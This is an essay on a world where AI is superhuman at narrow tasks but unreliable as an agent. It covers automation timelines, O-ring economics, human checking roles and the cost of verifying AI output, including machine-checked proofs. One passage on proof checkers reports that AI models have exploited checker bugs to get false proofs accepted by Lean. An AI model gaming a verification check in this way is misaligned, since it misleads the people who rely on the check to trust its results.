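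The shortage would also slow progress in mathematics and coding, but AI is already superhuman at some of this work, so the world would stay jagged. The shortage would still only cause a delay, because developers would keep adding chips, though more slowly. Even people who think the whole approach is wrong tend to describe delays. The forum post *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* argues that learning from video is an unsolved research problem that more computing power won't fix, but it accepts that somebody will eventually solve it.

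### Thirty years of driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best precedent for a gap that lasts decades. In July 1995, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles (98.2%), according to The Robot Report. They worked the throttle and brake themselves. One of them, Dean Pomerleau, told Carnegie Mellon University (2015) that they had expected full autonomy in 10 to 20 years. Twenty years after the trip, he thought commercial driverless cars were probably still five or ten years away. A car equipped by the supplier Delphi had just done 99% of its own driving from San Francisco to New York. In two decades, the share of the trip that needed a person had fallen only from 1.8% to 1%, although the newer car was probably handling more than the steering.

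Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, then grew quickly, from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Fortune reported more than half a million in November 2026. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 it would expect from human drivers in the same areas. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million earlier miles and found 68% fewer crashes that drivers have to report to the police. Waymo did worse than human drivers only in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

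Yet California doesn't currently let these cars carry passengers on its freeways. On November 5, three of them drove into a closed work zone on Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state restricted Waymo's permit on November 11, and that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in other states too, its second such pause of the year. Waymo's impressive averages don't resolve the state's concern, because its human benchmark leaves out freeways. They also don't show what kind of mistake the cars made. Most human drivers would understand that they should stay behind a line of patrol cars slowing traffic.

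Office agents probably won't need three decades. The 1995 project ran on about $20,000 worth of equipment and software, whereas the big technology companies announced $650 billion of AI spending this year. Self-driving cars spent some of those decades waiting for better sensors, which *The long road to autonomous vehicles* (Freeman 2017) listed among the things still missing 22 years after the trip. Waymo also has to build cars and map streets before it can expand, while a software company can give every customer a better agent on the same day. A bookkeeping agent can also practice on old accounts without putting anyone in physical danger.

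In other ways, though, driving is the easier problem. A trip has a clear goal, the rules are mostly written down, and a crash is obvious immediately. If automating driving took 30 years, automating a finance department could plausibly take a long time too.

### Chess teams and lagging parts

Chess gives some idea of how long people can stay useful after AI has overtaken them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer, and for years afterwards a good human-computer team could beat a computer playing alone. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. As programs improved, the human partners had less to add, and by the late 2010s strong players generally thought that a person contributed little or nothing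 to the best programs. The teams' advantage lasted perhaps 15 to 20 years, though nobody can date its end exactly.

That might be an underestimate for other work, because chess has fixed rules and clear results and so should be one of the first places where a human partner becomes useless. It might also be an overestimate. Chess programmers had tiny budgets for most of that time, and a team of human and computer needed only a slight advantage to win a tournament, whereas a firm will keep a supervisor only if the improvement is worth the salary.

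The historian Thomas Hughes noticed that the development of electrical systems often stalled on a single technical or social problem, which he called a "reverse salient". In One Useful Thing, Mollick argues that AI has these too. Models could already summarize a book well, but their slides were dull because they had to draw them by writing code. Then Google released an image generator good enough to produce a whole slide as a picture, and AI presentations suddenly improved. He expects more sudden improvements because AI companies concentrate on whatever is holding their models back. Memory may be one such bottleneck, since models don't permanently learn from the work they do.

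Mollick's lurches and MIT's rising tide can happen at the same time. Suppose a job has ten parts that all have to go right. An agent succeeds at nine of them 99% of the time and at the tenth only 10% of the time, so it completes about 9% of jobs. If developers bring the tenth part up to 99%, it completes about 90%. Researchers who rated each part separately, as Mertens and colleagues did, would see the average rise only from 90% to 99%. Employers could therefore have little warning before an agent became able to do a whole job.

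Hughes's idea can make problems look more temporary than they are, because people remember the ones that somebody solved. Electric cars were common in American cities around 1900, but their heavy, weak batteries held them back for about a century. Drivers could use gasoline, so there was less reason to spend heavily on better batteries. Firms could also work around unreliable agents by keeping people in the job, but that is expensive and gasoline was cheap, so firms may have more reason to fix the problem.

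### What could push back

The gap can last indefinitely only if the remaining problems get harder as agents get better.

Rising standards could keep the gap open for decades if firms keep giving agents bigger jobs in which mistakes do more harm. But employers already entrust big jobs to people who make mistakes, so human reliability is a natural place to stop raising the standard. Regulators might demand much more of AI than of people, though even a very high standard would only delay agents unless it kept rising. On the MIT study's assignments, failure rates halved about every two and a half years, and at that pace they would fall tenfold in about eight years.

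Airliners have been able to land themselves since the 1960s, but they still carry two pilots. This may be the closest precedent we have for people supervising capable machines for decades. The arrangement lasts partly because a crash could kill hundreds of people and partly because the law requires pilots. Two salaries are also a small part of what a flight costs, whereas in an office, a person who checks everything an agent does may cost more than the agent.

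Laws can preserve human work however good AI becomes. Mollick points out that the US Food and Drug Administration still requires people to review applications for new drugs, so faster discovery could create a longer queue. Legislators could keep a rule like that, or hold back general agents altogether, for as long as they liked. Many legal barriers are less permanent. California has told Waymo that to return to the freeways it must prove its cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, though the state hasn't given a date. And if one country lets agents work alone and they do well, other countries will find it harder to justify keeping them out.

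Attackers could make the gap more durable. Someone trying to defraud a purchasing agent can invent a new kind of invoice, whereas a chess program's opponent has to follow fixed rules. If attackers and defenders both get better AI, the share of attacks that succeed might stay the same for decades, regardless of general progress. Whether agents would need human supervision depends on how high that share is. Spammers and spam filters have been competing since the 1990s, yet people don't hire someone to screen their email for spam. A firm can also limit how much an agent can lose, for instance by having a manager approve large payments to new suppliers. I expect this to preserve some human checks for a very long time, but only where agents deal with strangers and a single mistake is expensive.

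Slow feedback mostly delays progress. A company that judges its strategies after ten years gets only three results in three decades. But if 10,000 companies used the same model, its developer could learn from 10,000 results after the first ten years. Some of the lessons would be out of date by then, and companies might refuse to share their results. The wait for results could easily keep AI from becoming superhuman at strategy until the 2040s. People wouldn't necessarily stay in charge of strategy that long, since human strategists face the same delay.

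### The profit from closing the gap

Developers have a large financial incentive to overcome these obstacles. Suppose ten million office jobs pay $60,000 a year, and an agent can do each of them if a person spends half her time checking its work. Removing the checks would save $30,000 per job, or $300 billion a year. A developer whose agent needed no checking could charge for a good part of that every year, so a purely technical obstacle would last only if it were very hard to solve.

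But the reward for removing the human supervisor shrinks as agents improve. If one person could supervise 100 agents, removing her would save only $600 per job, or $6 billion in total. A firm might happily keep paying for her as insurance. Mollick describes a study in which GPT-4.1 took two days to reproduce 12 Cochrane reviews, which are careful summaries of medical research. He estimates that the work would have taken about 12 years of a person's time. The model couldn't open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data. This caused less than 1% of the errors, but an expert still had to deal with those cases.

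An arrangement like that could last for decades because hardly anyone would gain much by ending it. But it would only slightly resemble the jagged-capability world, since most of the work would go ahead unsupervised and the remaining experts would spend their time on exceptions.

### A panel that expects decades

Many experts expect a long wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports a survey of AI specialists and of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Between April 20 and May 11, they predicted whether, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, and if so, when.

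The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

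The jagged-capability world would probably end before these dates. An AI wouldn't qualify as AGI if it fell short in a single occupation, or if it matched an average accountant without beating the best. Firms could let agents like that work alone long before the panel agreed that AGI had arrived.

The panel has also been too cautious about benchmarks. It expected the 80% time horizon to reach between three and four hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed. The median expert expected eight-hour tasks by 2030, but Naam's estimate for September 2026 was 26.7 hours. Among the other forecasters in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The panel's errors about benchmarks don't mean it is wrong about every office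 job.

Six months after the panel answered, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The panel had put a similar milestone more than 20 years later. The November evidence about AI research explains part of the difference, but much of it is disagreement about whether progress on things researchers can measure will carry over to everything else. Even the panel's median expert mostly expects a delay rather than a permanent gap, since she gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century. The other 20% includes a permanent gap, along with bans, wars and anything else that might prevent AGI.

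## What work people would do

If AI were superhuman at narrow tasks but unreliable as a general agent, it would do a large part of many office jobs and people would do the rest. In some of these jobs, pay could rise even as people's share of the work shrank, because the few tasks left to them would determine how much all the others were worth.

### Why one weak link keeps people employed

In the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of production, one bad step can ruin the whole product. Kremer named the theory after the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes the economist David Autor applying the theory to automation. Autor argued that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

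Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, turn the idea into a model of a single job. Output is the product of the quality of every task. A worker divides her time among the tasks she does herself, and the quality of each is proportional to the time she spends on it. The firm can also rent machines that do a task at a fixed quality θ. As *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains, if a job has n tasks and machines do k of them, output is

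Y = θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where h is the worker's time and a is her productivity.

Suppose a job has four tasks, the worker has eight hours, and a is 1, so the quality of a task equals the hours she spends on it. Working alone, she gives each task two hours and produces 2⁴, or 16. If a machine takes over one task at quality 2, matching her own, she can spend two hours and 40 minutes on each of the others, and output rises to 38. A machine half as good as she was would still raise output from 16 to 19.

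| Tasks automated | Output if θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 4 | θ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| One | 19 | 38 | 76 | 152 |
| Two | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Three | 8 | 64 | 512 | 4,096 |
| All four | 1 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |

With machines of quality 4, the firm does best by automating three tasks and having the worker spend all day on the fourth. Automating that task too would halve output, from 512 to 256. The output the firm would lose without her is 48 when machine quality is 2 and 256 when it is 4. It peaks at 432 when quality is 6, then falls to zero when quality reaches 8. She therefore stops adding output once a machine does the last task as well as she does when she spends all day on it. The firm may replace her before then, because it would also save her wage.

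One reader of the explainer concluded from this that office workers will become more and more valuable until suddenly they aren't. Gans and Goldfarb similarly find that firms may automate several tasks at once even if the machines improve smoothly. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) also find, in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, that small improvements in AI can change a job a lot when the AI carries out a run of neighboring steps without handing each one back to a person.

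The example probably exaggerates how much the worker gains from extra time. Someone who spends eight hours preparing for a negotiation instead of two is unlikely to be four times as good at it. If preparation stops helping after three hours, automation mostly gives her a shorter day or leaves the firm with more workers than it needs.

Even if each worker becomes more valuable, the firm may need fewer of them. If ten people make one calculator a day each and automation lets each make ten, one person can meet the old demand. The other nine keep their jobs only if customers respond to lower prices by buying about ten times as many calculators. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent", but this can happen only if people want much more of whatever the job produces.

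The number of tasks in a job matters too. A management consultant analyzes data, makes slides, reassures clients and coordinates a team, so a firm that automates one of these tasks still has to pay her. A long-haul truck driver, by contrast, mostly drives. Automating the only task left in a job saves a whole salary, so firms will spend more on it than on automating one task of twenty. Consultants could therefore fare better than truck drivers in a jagged-capability world, even though AI can already help with much more of a consultant's work.

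Pay also depends on which tasks remain, according to research by Autor and Neil Thompson that Gans describes in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder and fewer people qualify for it, so wages can rise while employment falls. If AI takes over the hardest part of a job, more people can do what is left, so employment can rise while wages fall. Both would happen in a jagged-capability world, since AI would be superhuman at some expert tasks and unreliable at some ordinary ones.

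### What it is worth to know the weak spots

Firms would pay people partly for knowing when to trust AI. Users meet more errors than they would expect from the AI's average quality, as the bridge with uneven spans illustrated. In Gans's full model of jagged intelligence, a typical task falls in a gap twice as long as the average one, which doubles the expected error from 1/(6λ) to 1/(3λ), where λ is the density of the AI's knowledge.

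A user who knows where the gaps are can avoid them. She uses the AI only when σ²(x), the expected error on the task in front of her, is less than q, the error she can afford. Otherwise she does without it. Her average benefit is

E[max(0, 1 − σ²(x)/q)]

where 1 is the benefit of a perfect answer. When λ is exactly 1/(3q), someone who can't see the gaps gains nothing on average from using the AI, while someone who can see them gains 0.34 per task. If mistakes cost twice as much, the first user should avoid the AI altogether, but the second still gains 0.18. If mistakes cost half as much, the benefits are 0.50 and 0.55.

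So knowing an AI's weak spots is worth most when the AI is barely good enough to use, and much less once it is comfortably reliable. A firm with a barely usable agent should be willing to pay well for an experienced employee who can say which of its reports to reread. In the model, she knows the error on every task exactly, which nobody does in practice. Gans also finds that people learn the weak spots slowly when tasks differ in many ways, and a new AI model may have different ones.

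### Goals, checks, exceptions and responsibility

In a finance department where agents do most of the work, a person would decide whether to pay suppliers early to keep their goodwill. Someone would check a sample of the agents' entries. If an invoice matched no order because two managers had made a deal over lunch, an agent would pass the problem to an employee who could ask them. A finance director would sign the accounts, and might lose her job if they were wrong.

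Some of these roles would last longer than others. Setting goals could keep many people busy if writing specifications takes as much labor as Kruer expects. People wouldn't need to check work wherever a program can do it. Exceptions would become rarer as agents improve, although a growing firm might still have plenty.

Of the reasons people would still have work, the need for someone to take responsibility depends least on what AI can do. *What will remain for people to do* includes "moral limits" among the limits to automation, meaning tasks where people believe a human should exercise moral judgment. For example, a patient may want a doctor to decide about ending treatment even if an AI's advice is better. But one person can take responsibility for a lot of work. A finance director who used to sign for a department of 30 can sign for a department of AI agents, and her responsibility doesn't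 create jobs for the other 29 people.

### Programmers

AI is furthest along in programming, and programmers still have plenty to do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The order itself had only a small effect. Each developer's output, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the code), began to rise when they started using AI and doubled after about nine months of use.

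The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so colleagues had more than twice as much changed code to review. The share of changes that somebody later reversed didn't rise. Requests to fix bugs rose to 2.6 times their old rate, compared with 2.1 times for requests to add features, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs were old ones or came from AI. Developers at this company worked about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

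Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. The bottleneck formula gives a 30% increase if coding was 36% of the work and AI made it 2.8 times as fast. That share is close to Narayanan's estimate that coding was about a third of an engineer's job, though activity is only a rough measure of speed. The rest of the work still seems to be going at about its old pace, as expected if people are the bottleneck.

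Checking should then be one of the main human jobs, but a lot of code gets little of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that no one else reviewed or commented on 79% of the accepted changes that people wrote with AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. Reviewers typically looked at a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes. The median gap was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappears when the study weights the results by contributor. For the "fleet operators" in the study, the share with a human review fell from about half in early 2024 to under 30%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line on every kind of change.

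The code may need less checking than it used to, which would fit the steady rate of reversals at He's company. But people reverse a change only when they notice a problem, and they will notice fewer problems if they don't read the code. Either way, programmers' jobs can't depend for long on checking that many teams already skip.

### Mathematicians

In mathematics, AI is superhuman at part of the job, and a computer can check the proofs. The Lean community certified the Riemann proof without anyone having to read it line by line. This almost eliminates the human role of checking proofs, at least when someone has written the proof in a formal language.

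Many proofs are still written in ordinary prose. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) describes how he checks a promising AI argument. He asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with it, then reads it critically himself. He doesn't treat the models' agreement as conclusive, because their errors aren't independent. *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026) quotes a British academy's list of what will remain essential for people to do, which includes finding promising questions, supplying key ideas, judging whether AI's results are reliable, understanding them and putting them to use.

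In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimates that AI makes him about 50% more productive, even though it often does hours of his work in minutes. He still has to think of theorems worth proving and reorganize the results until they make sense. He suspects the gain isn't larger partly because he has kept his old way of working. But he thinks that if doing mathematics includes understanding it, there is a limit to how fast he can go, however good AI becomes.

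If understanding is the bottleneck, society might want more people who can provide it. The computer scientist Amit Sahai (2026) makes this case in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, a post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog. He imagines an AI that designs a one-terawatt fusion plant based on principles no human had thought of. The AI might prove the design safe, but the proof would apply only to a mathematical model of the plant, and somebody would have to understand how well the model fits reality. Sahai wants groups of mathematicians to spend months at a time understanding such ideas, with AI's help, so that humanity can call on them before a big decision.

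Sahai considers the objection that AI will make each mathematician so effective that fewer could do the job. He answers that deep understanding takes time and that human biology limits how much one person can take on. This is a good reason to expect the work to need many people, but it doesn't show that anyone would pay them. A government might accept another AI's assessment of the plant, particularly if such assessments had been right before. Sahai calls that position serious but rejects it because he values human agency.

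*Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), by another mathematician, predicts that AI will soon be as creative as the best human mathematicians, and probably much more so. In that case mathematicians would not be needed even for the creative part of research, and their work would depend on whether society valued their understanding for its own sake.

*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. One respondent feared that a university would compare $2,000 worth of AI with a postdoc who costs $40,000 a year. Another thought it equally plausible that AI would increase the demand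 for mathematicians. The survey spread through email lists and group chats, so worried people may have been more likely to answer, and Brandenberger and colleagues describe it as an informal temperature check. Almost all the answers came before October 6, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026), an anonymous PhD student says they are leaving because they feel the profession is turning into something unrecognizable, not because of job security or AI's superior ability. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) models this kind of loss. In the model, a machine that could do someone's job can make the work feel less meaningful while they are still employed, so employers may have to pay more to keep people in it.

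In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) describes the field he hopes for, in which AI helps sustain the community of mathematicians and their understanding. He told an audience at Harvard in November that the future was "quite bright", according to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics*. For now, though, the people Sahai wants more of are less inclined to stay.

### Radiologists

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because within five or ten years AI would read scans better than they could. Yet in 2025 American hospitals were still having trouble hiring enough radiologists. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* counts more than 870 AI tools for radiology that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. Most of these tools do something narrow, and approval doesn't necessarily mean that hospitals use them much.

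The O-ring model offers one explanation. Radiologists also advise other doctors, compare scans with a patient's history and decide what to examine next, and they can do more of this if AI handles the routine images. Another explanation is rising demand. If reading images takes 40% of a radiologist's time and AI doubles her reading speed, each patient takes 20% less of her time. Hospitals would need just as many radiologists if they scanned 25% more patients, which is plausible in an aging population.

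Under either explanation, the job could still change. Gans describes two ways a hospital might reorganize once AI reads the images. Radiologists could both advise doctors and oversee the AI, or a senior clinician could do the advising while a specialist monitors the software. Someone whose main talent was spotting faint shadows might not be the best candidate for any of these roles. The number of radiologists could hold steady even if the image-reading skill they used to be paid for became almost worthless.

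### Whether a person improves on AI alone

All this assumes that a person adds something to the result, and experiments suggest that often isn't so. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was the stronger partner and worsen them when the AI was.

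A reviewer can easily make a good system worse. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans and gets 900 right. A doctor reviews them and corrects half of the 100 mistakes, but she also overrules 8% of the correct readings. That fixes 50 readings and spoils 72, so the team gets 878 right. If she overruled 2% of the correct readings, the team would get 932 right. But if the AI alone got 990 right, a doctor who corrected half the mistakes and overruled 2% of the correct readings would fix five and spoil about 20. She would have to overrule fewer than about one correct reading in 200 to improve on the AI's accuracy.

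So a checker has to become more careful about overruling AI as it improves, even if she still catches the same share of its mistakes. The consultants who chose the wrong brand on GPT-4's advice had the opposite problem of overruling it too rarely. Knowing where the AI was weak would have helped in both cases, and this knowledge is valuable in Gans's model.

There is also a good case for teams. Margondai and colleagues note that most of the 106 experiments predate the best language models and often used simple systems that sorted things into categories. Results varied greatly, and teams did better at creating things than at making decisions. Experiments on single decisions also leave out most of what people contribute to a job, such as finding a missing invoice or noticing that a client is unhappy. An AI that beats every doctor at reading scans may still need a doctor to find out that a patient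 moved during the scan.

In a jagged-capability world, people and AI would often do better to divide the work than to do the same tasks together. People would let AI work alone on the tasks where it was clearly better and do the rest themselves. The division would keep changing, and in some jobs people would eventually have little to add, as happened to the human partners in chess teams.

### Whether the checkers would lose their skill

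A person who hands most of her work to AI may become worse at the part she keeps. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Margondai and colleagues recount that experienced doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before AI assistance became routine at their hospitals, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards.

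This was an observational study, and critics have raised serious objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study covered only 19 doctors and didn't report how long they took to withdraw the instrument, which also affects how many adenomas they find. If the doctors had lost skill, one would expect significant falls in the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths, but neither fell significantly. The result justifies a trial in which researchers randomly assign doctors to periods with and without AI.

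Older evidence from pilots shows that automation left their manual skills largely intact but made them worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. A person needs those skills to handle exceptions. But two reviews covering 79 and 54 classroom studies found that calculators improved students' skills. Margondai and colleagues think generative AI could have a different effect because it also does the composing and reasoning, but they regard this as a weakly supported hypothesis.

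Even a moderate loss of skill would matter in the O-ring example. Suppose machines do three tasks at quality 4, and lack of practice makes the worker 25% less productive at the fourth. Output falls from 512 to 384. The firm still needs her, but machines now have to reach only quality 6, instead of 8, to replace her completely.

Firms can have people do some work that AI could do. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, assumes that doing one task makes people better at related ones. If so, workers may keep doing some automatable tasks as practice, and automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks may hardly raise output. Airlines already do something similar when they make pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators.

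This works less well for beginners, whose practice is more expensive and who may take their skills to another employer. A firm that uses agents for junior work saves money immediately but runs short of experts later. If careers last 40 years and recruitment stops, about a quarter of the experts will have retired after ten years, and replacing them may take another ten. One respondent to the mathematics survey recalled that their first paper came from simple, tedious calculations that an older student needed. The respondent would like mathematicians to keep giving such projects to PhD students, even when ChatGPT could do them.

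## Which institutions such a world would need

No society could train enough experts to read everything that AI produced, since an agent can draft a hundred contracts in the time a lawyer takes to read one. In a jagged-capability world, regulators, professions and insurers would therefore have to organize themselves around the difficulty of finding out which AI answers to trust.

### Cheap answers and expensive checks

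Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of the economy on this imbalance. Each task i has a cost of automation, c_A, and a cost of verification, c_H:

c_A(i) = Hᵢ/(K(A + P))

c_H(i) = w × t(i)/S

In the first formula, Hᵢ is the task's complexity, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is private data. In the second, S and w are the checker's experience and wage, and t(i) is the time before anyone can tell whether the result was right. That time is milliseconds for some programming errors but may be years for an investment in a startup.

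Automation gets cheaper as chips and data accumulate, but verification mostly doesn't, because people gain experience slowly and charge more as they gain it. Suppose a checker has four times her colleague's experience and checks four times as many results in the same time. If she earns three times as much as he does, each result costs three quarters as much to check. If she earns six times as much, each result costs 1.5 times as much.

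A firm uses AI when automating a task costs less than paying a person to do it, and it can afford to check the result when verification costs less than the task's safety budget. Catalini and colleagues use these two comparisons to sort work into four zones.

| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | Safe industrial zone (proving a formal theorem) | Runaway risk zone (writing a ten-year business plan) |
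| A person is cheaper than AI | Human artisan zone (repairing a boiler) | Pure tacit zone (earning a supplier's trust) |

In the runaway risk zone, a firm saves money by not checking its agents' work, while other people bear part of the harm from the agents' mistakes. In the model, agents' work counts as useful only in the safe industrial zone. If that zone contains 20% of tasks, 100 units of agent labor add only 20 units of useful work. If cheaper checking widened the zone to 50% of tasks, it would increase useful work as much as buying two and a half times as many agents.

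The paper's "measurability gap" can mislead when AI's abilities are uneven. It is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. If both shares are 50%, the gap is zero, but the two halves might contain different tasks, and then people couldn't afford to check any of the tasks that AI does cheaply. A better measure would be the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply and nobody can afford to check.

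The model also undervalues unchecked work, which it treats as worthless or worse. An agent that makes a $500 mistake on 1% of its tasks loses $5 per task on average, so a $20 check isn't worth making. If it fails 30% of the time at another task that looks similar, the expected loss is $150 and the check is worth making. Firms therefore need to know how often an agent fails at a given task to decide whether to check its work.

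### What the Riemann proof settled

Checking is easiest in formal mathematics. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic, generally by a computer because there are so many steps. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on November 20 consists of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Reading that many pages at 50 a day would take almost 14 years.

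Computers took hours to check the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. On the day the proof was released, Sutherland reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that every file compiled and that an independently written checker had accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes. The Lean and Mathlib communities' certificate, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), came out the next day and cites dozens of people who had compiled the code. A version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original, appeared on November 25. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records successful checks of both versions.

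Nobody had to trust Claude, because a checker only has to confirm that each step of a proof follows the rules, so it can be far simpler than whatever found the proof. The checker could have a bug, though. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs this year, and that people began to worry that an agent might exploit one instead of writing a proof. Kruer says that models have got false proofs past Lean in this way, but Breitner hasn't seen an agent try it without being told to. Because different programs are unlikely to share a bug, Lean's developers encouraged people to write more checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner also wrote one that has a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory.

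A proof checker can't verify that a formal statement means what people think it means. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes out what looks like Fermat's last theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. His version is false because it allows a, b and c to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A Lean expert would spot this immediately, and experts had vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone proved it. But the AI company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptions that fit no general pattern.

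People can also misread what a machine has checked. For about 38 of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a hurried reader could easily assume that the machine had checked the whole result.

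Understanding a proof takes much longer than certifying it. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof with help from several AI models, and the guide still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

Formal mathematics needs a shared library of definitions that experts have read. Mathlib, Lean's main library, already plays this role. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large effort to extend such work but warns that a rushed one would be more likely to do lasting damage than merely waste resources. Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat verification tools as public goods. A library like this is a good candidate because everyone who uses it benefits from the experts' work, so no single user has enough reason to pay for it.

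Some software can be checked in the same way. According to Lean's website, Amazon's cloud business proves security properties of Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what. The proofs apply to a model of the software, so engineers also run the model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results.

### Work without a proof checker

Checking can take far more work elsewhere. Eleven weeks of work on METR's assessment of Anthropic produced only a rough estimate, and METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. No amount of computing power would have reduced that work to a 28-minute check.

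Code review can be only partly automated. Tests catch many mistakes, but a person has to judge whether the code will be easy to maintain and whether it does what the customer needed. Many teams already skip that human review for AI-written code. The difference between machine-checked and unchecked work is clear even within mathematics. Buzzard reports that three of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

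AI can help check ordinary prose. According to Torres, another mathematician's 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared online on the same day as the Riemann proof, and readers using AI reported problems in it within hours. But finding a fault is easier than showing that there are none. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI reviewers can create false confidence because they share blind spots with the AI they review.

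Suppose an AI agent makes a mistake in 10% of its reports and a second model reviewing them misses a tenth of those mistakes. If the misses are independent, only 1% of reports still contain a mistake after review. If half the mistakes come from a blind spot that both models share, the reviewer misses all of those and a tenth of the others, so the share rises to 5.5%, more than five times what a firm assuming independence would expect. Using models from different developers could help, though their training data overlap a lot.

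### Certificates and jaggedness profiles

A regulator could approve an AI system for one task without approving it for others. The US Food and Drug Administration already does this. In 2018 it authorized IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, and gives a result without a doctor reading the image. In the trial it correctly identified about 87% of patients who had more than a mild form of the disease and about 90% of those who didn't. The authorization doesn't depend on how well the system would read a chest X-ray, because it doesn't cover that use.

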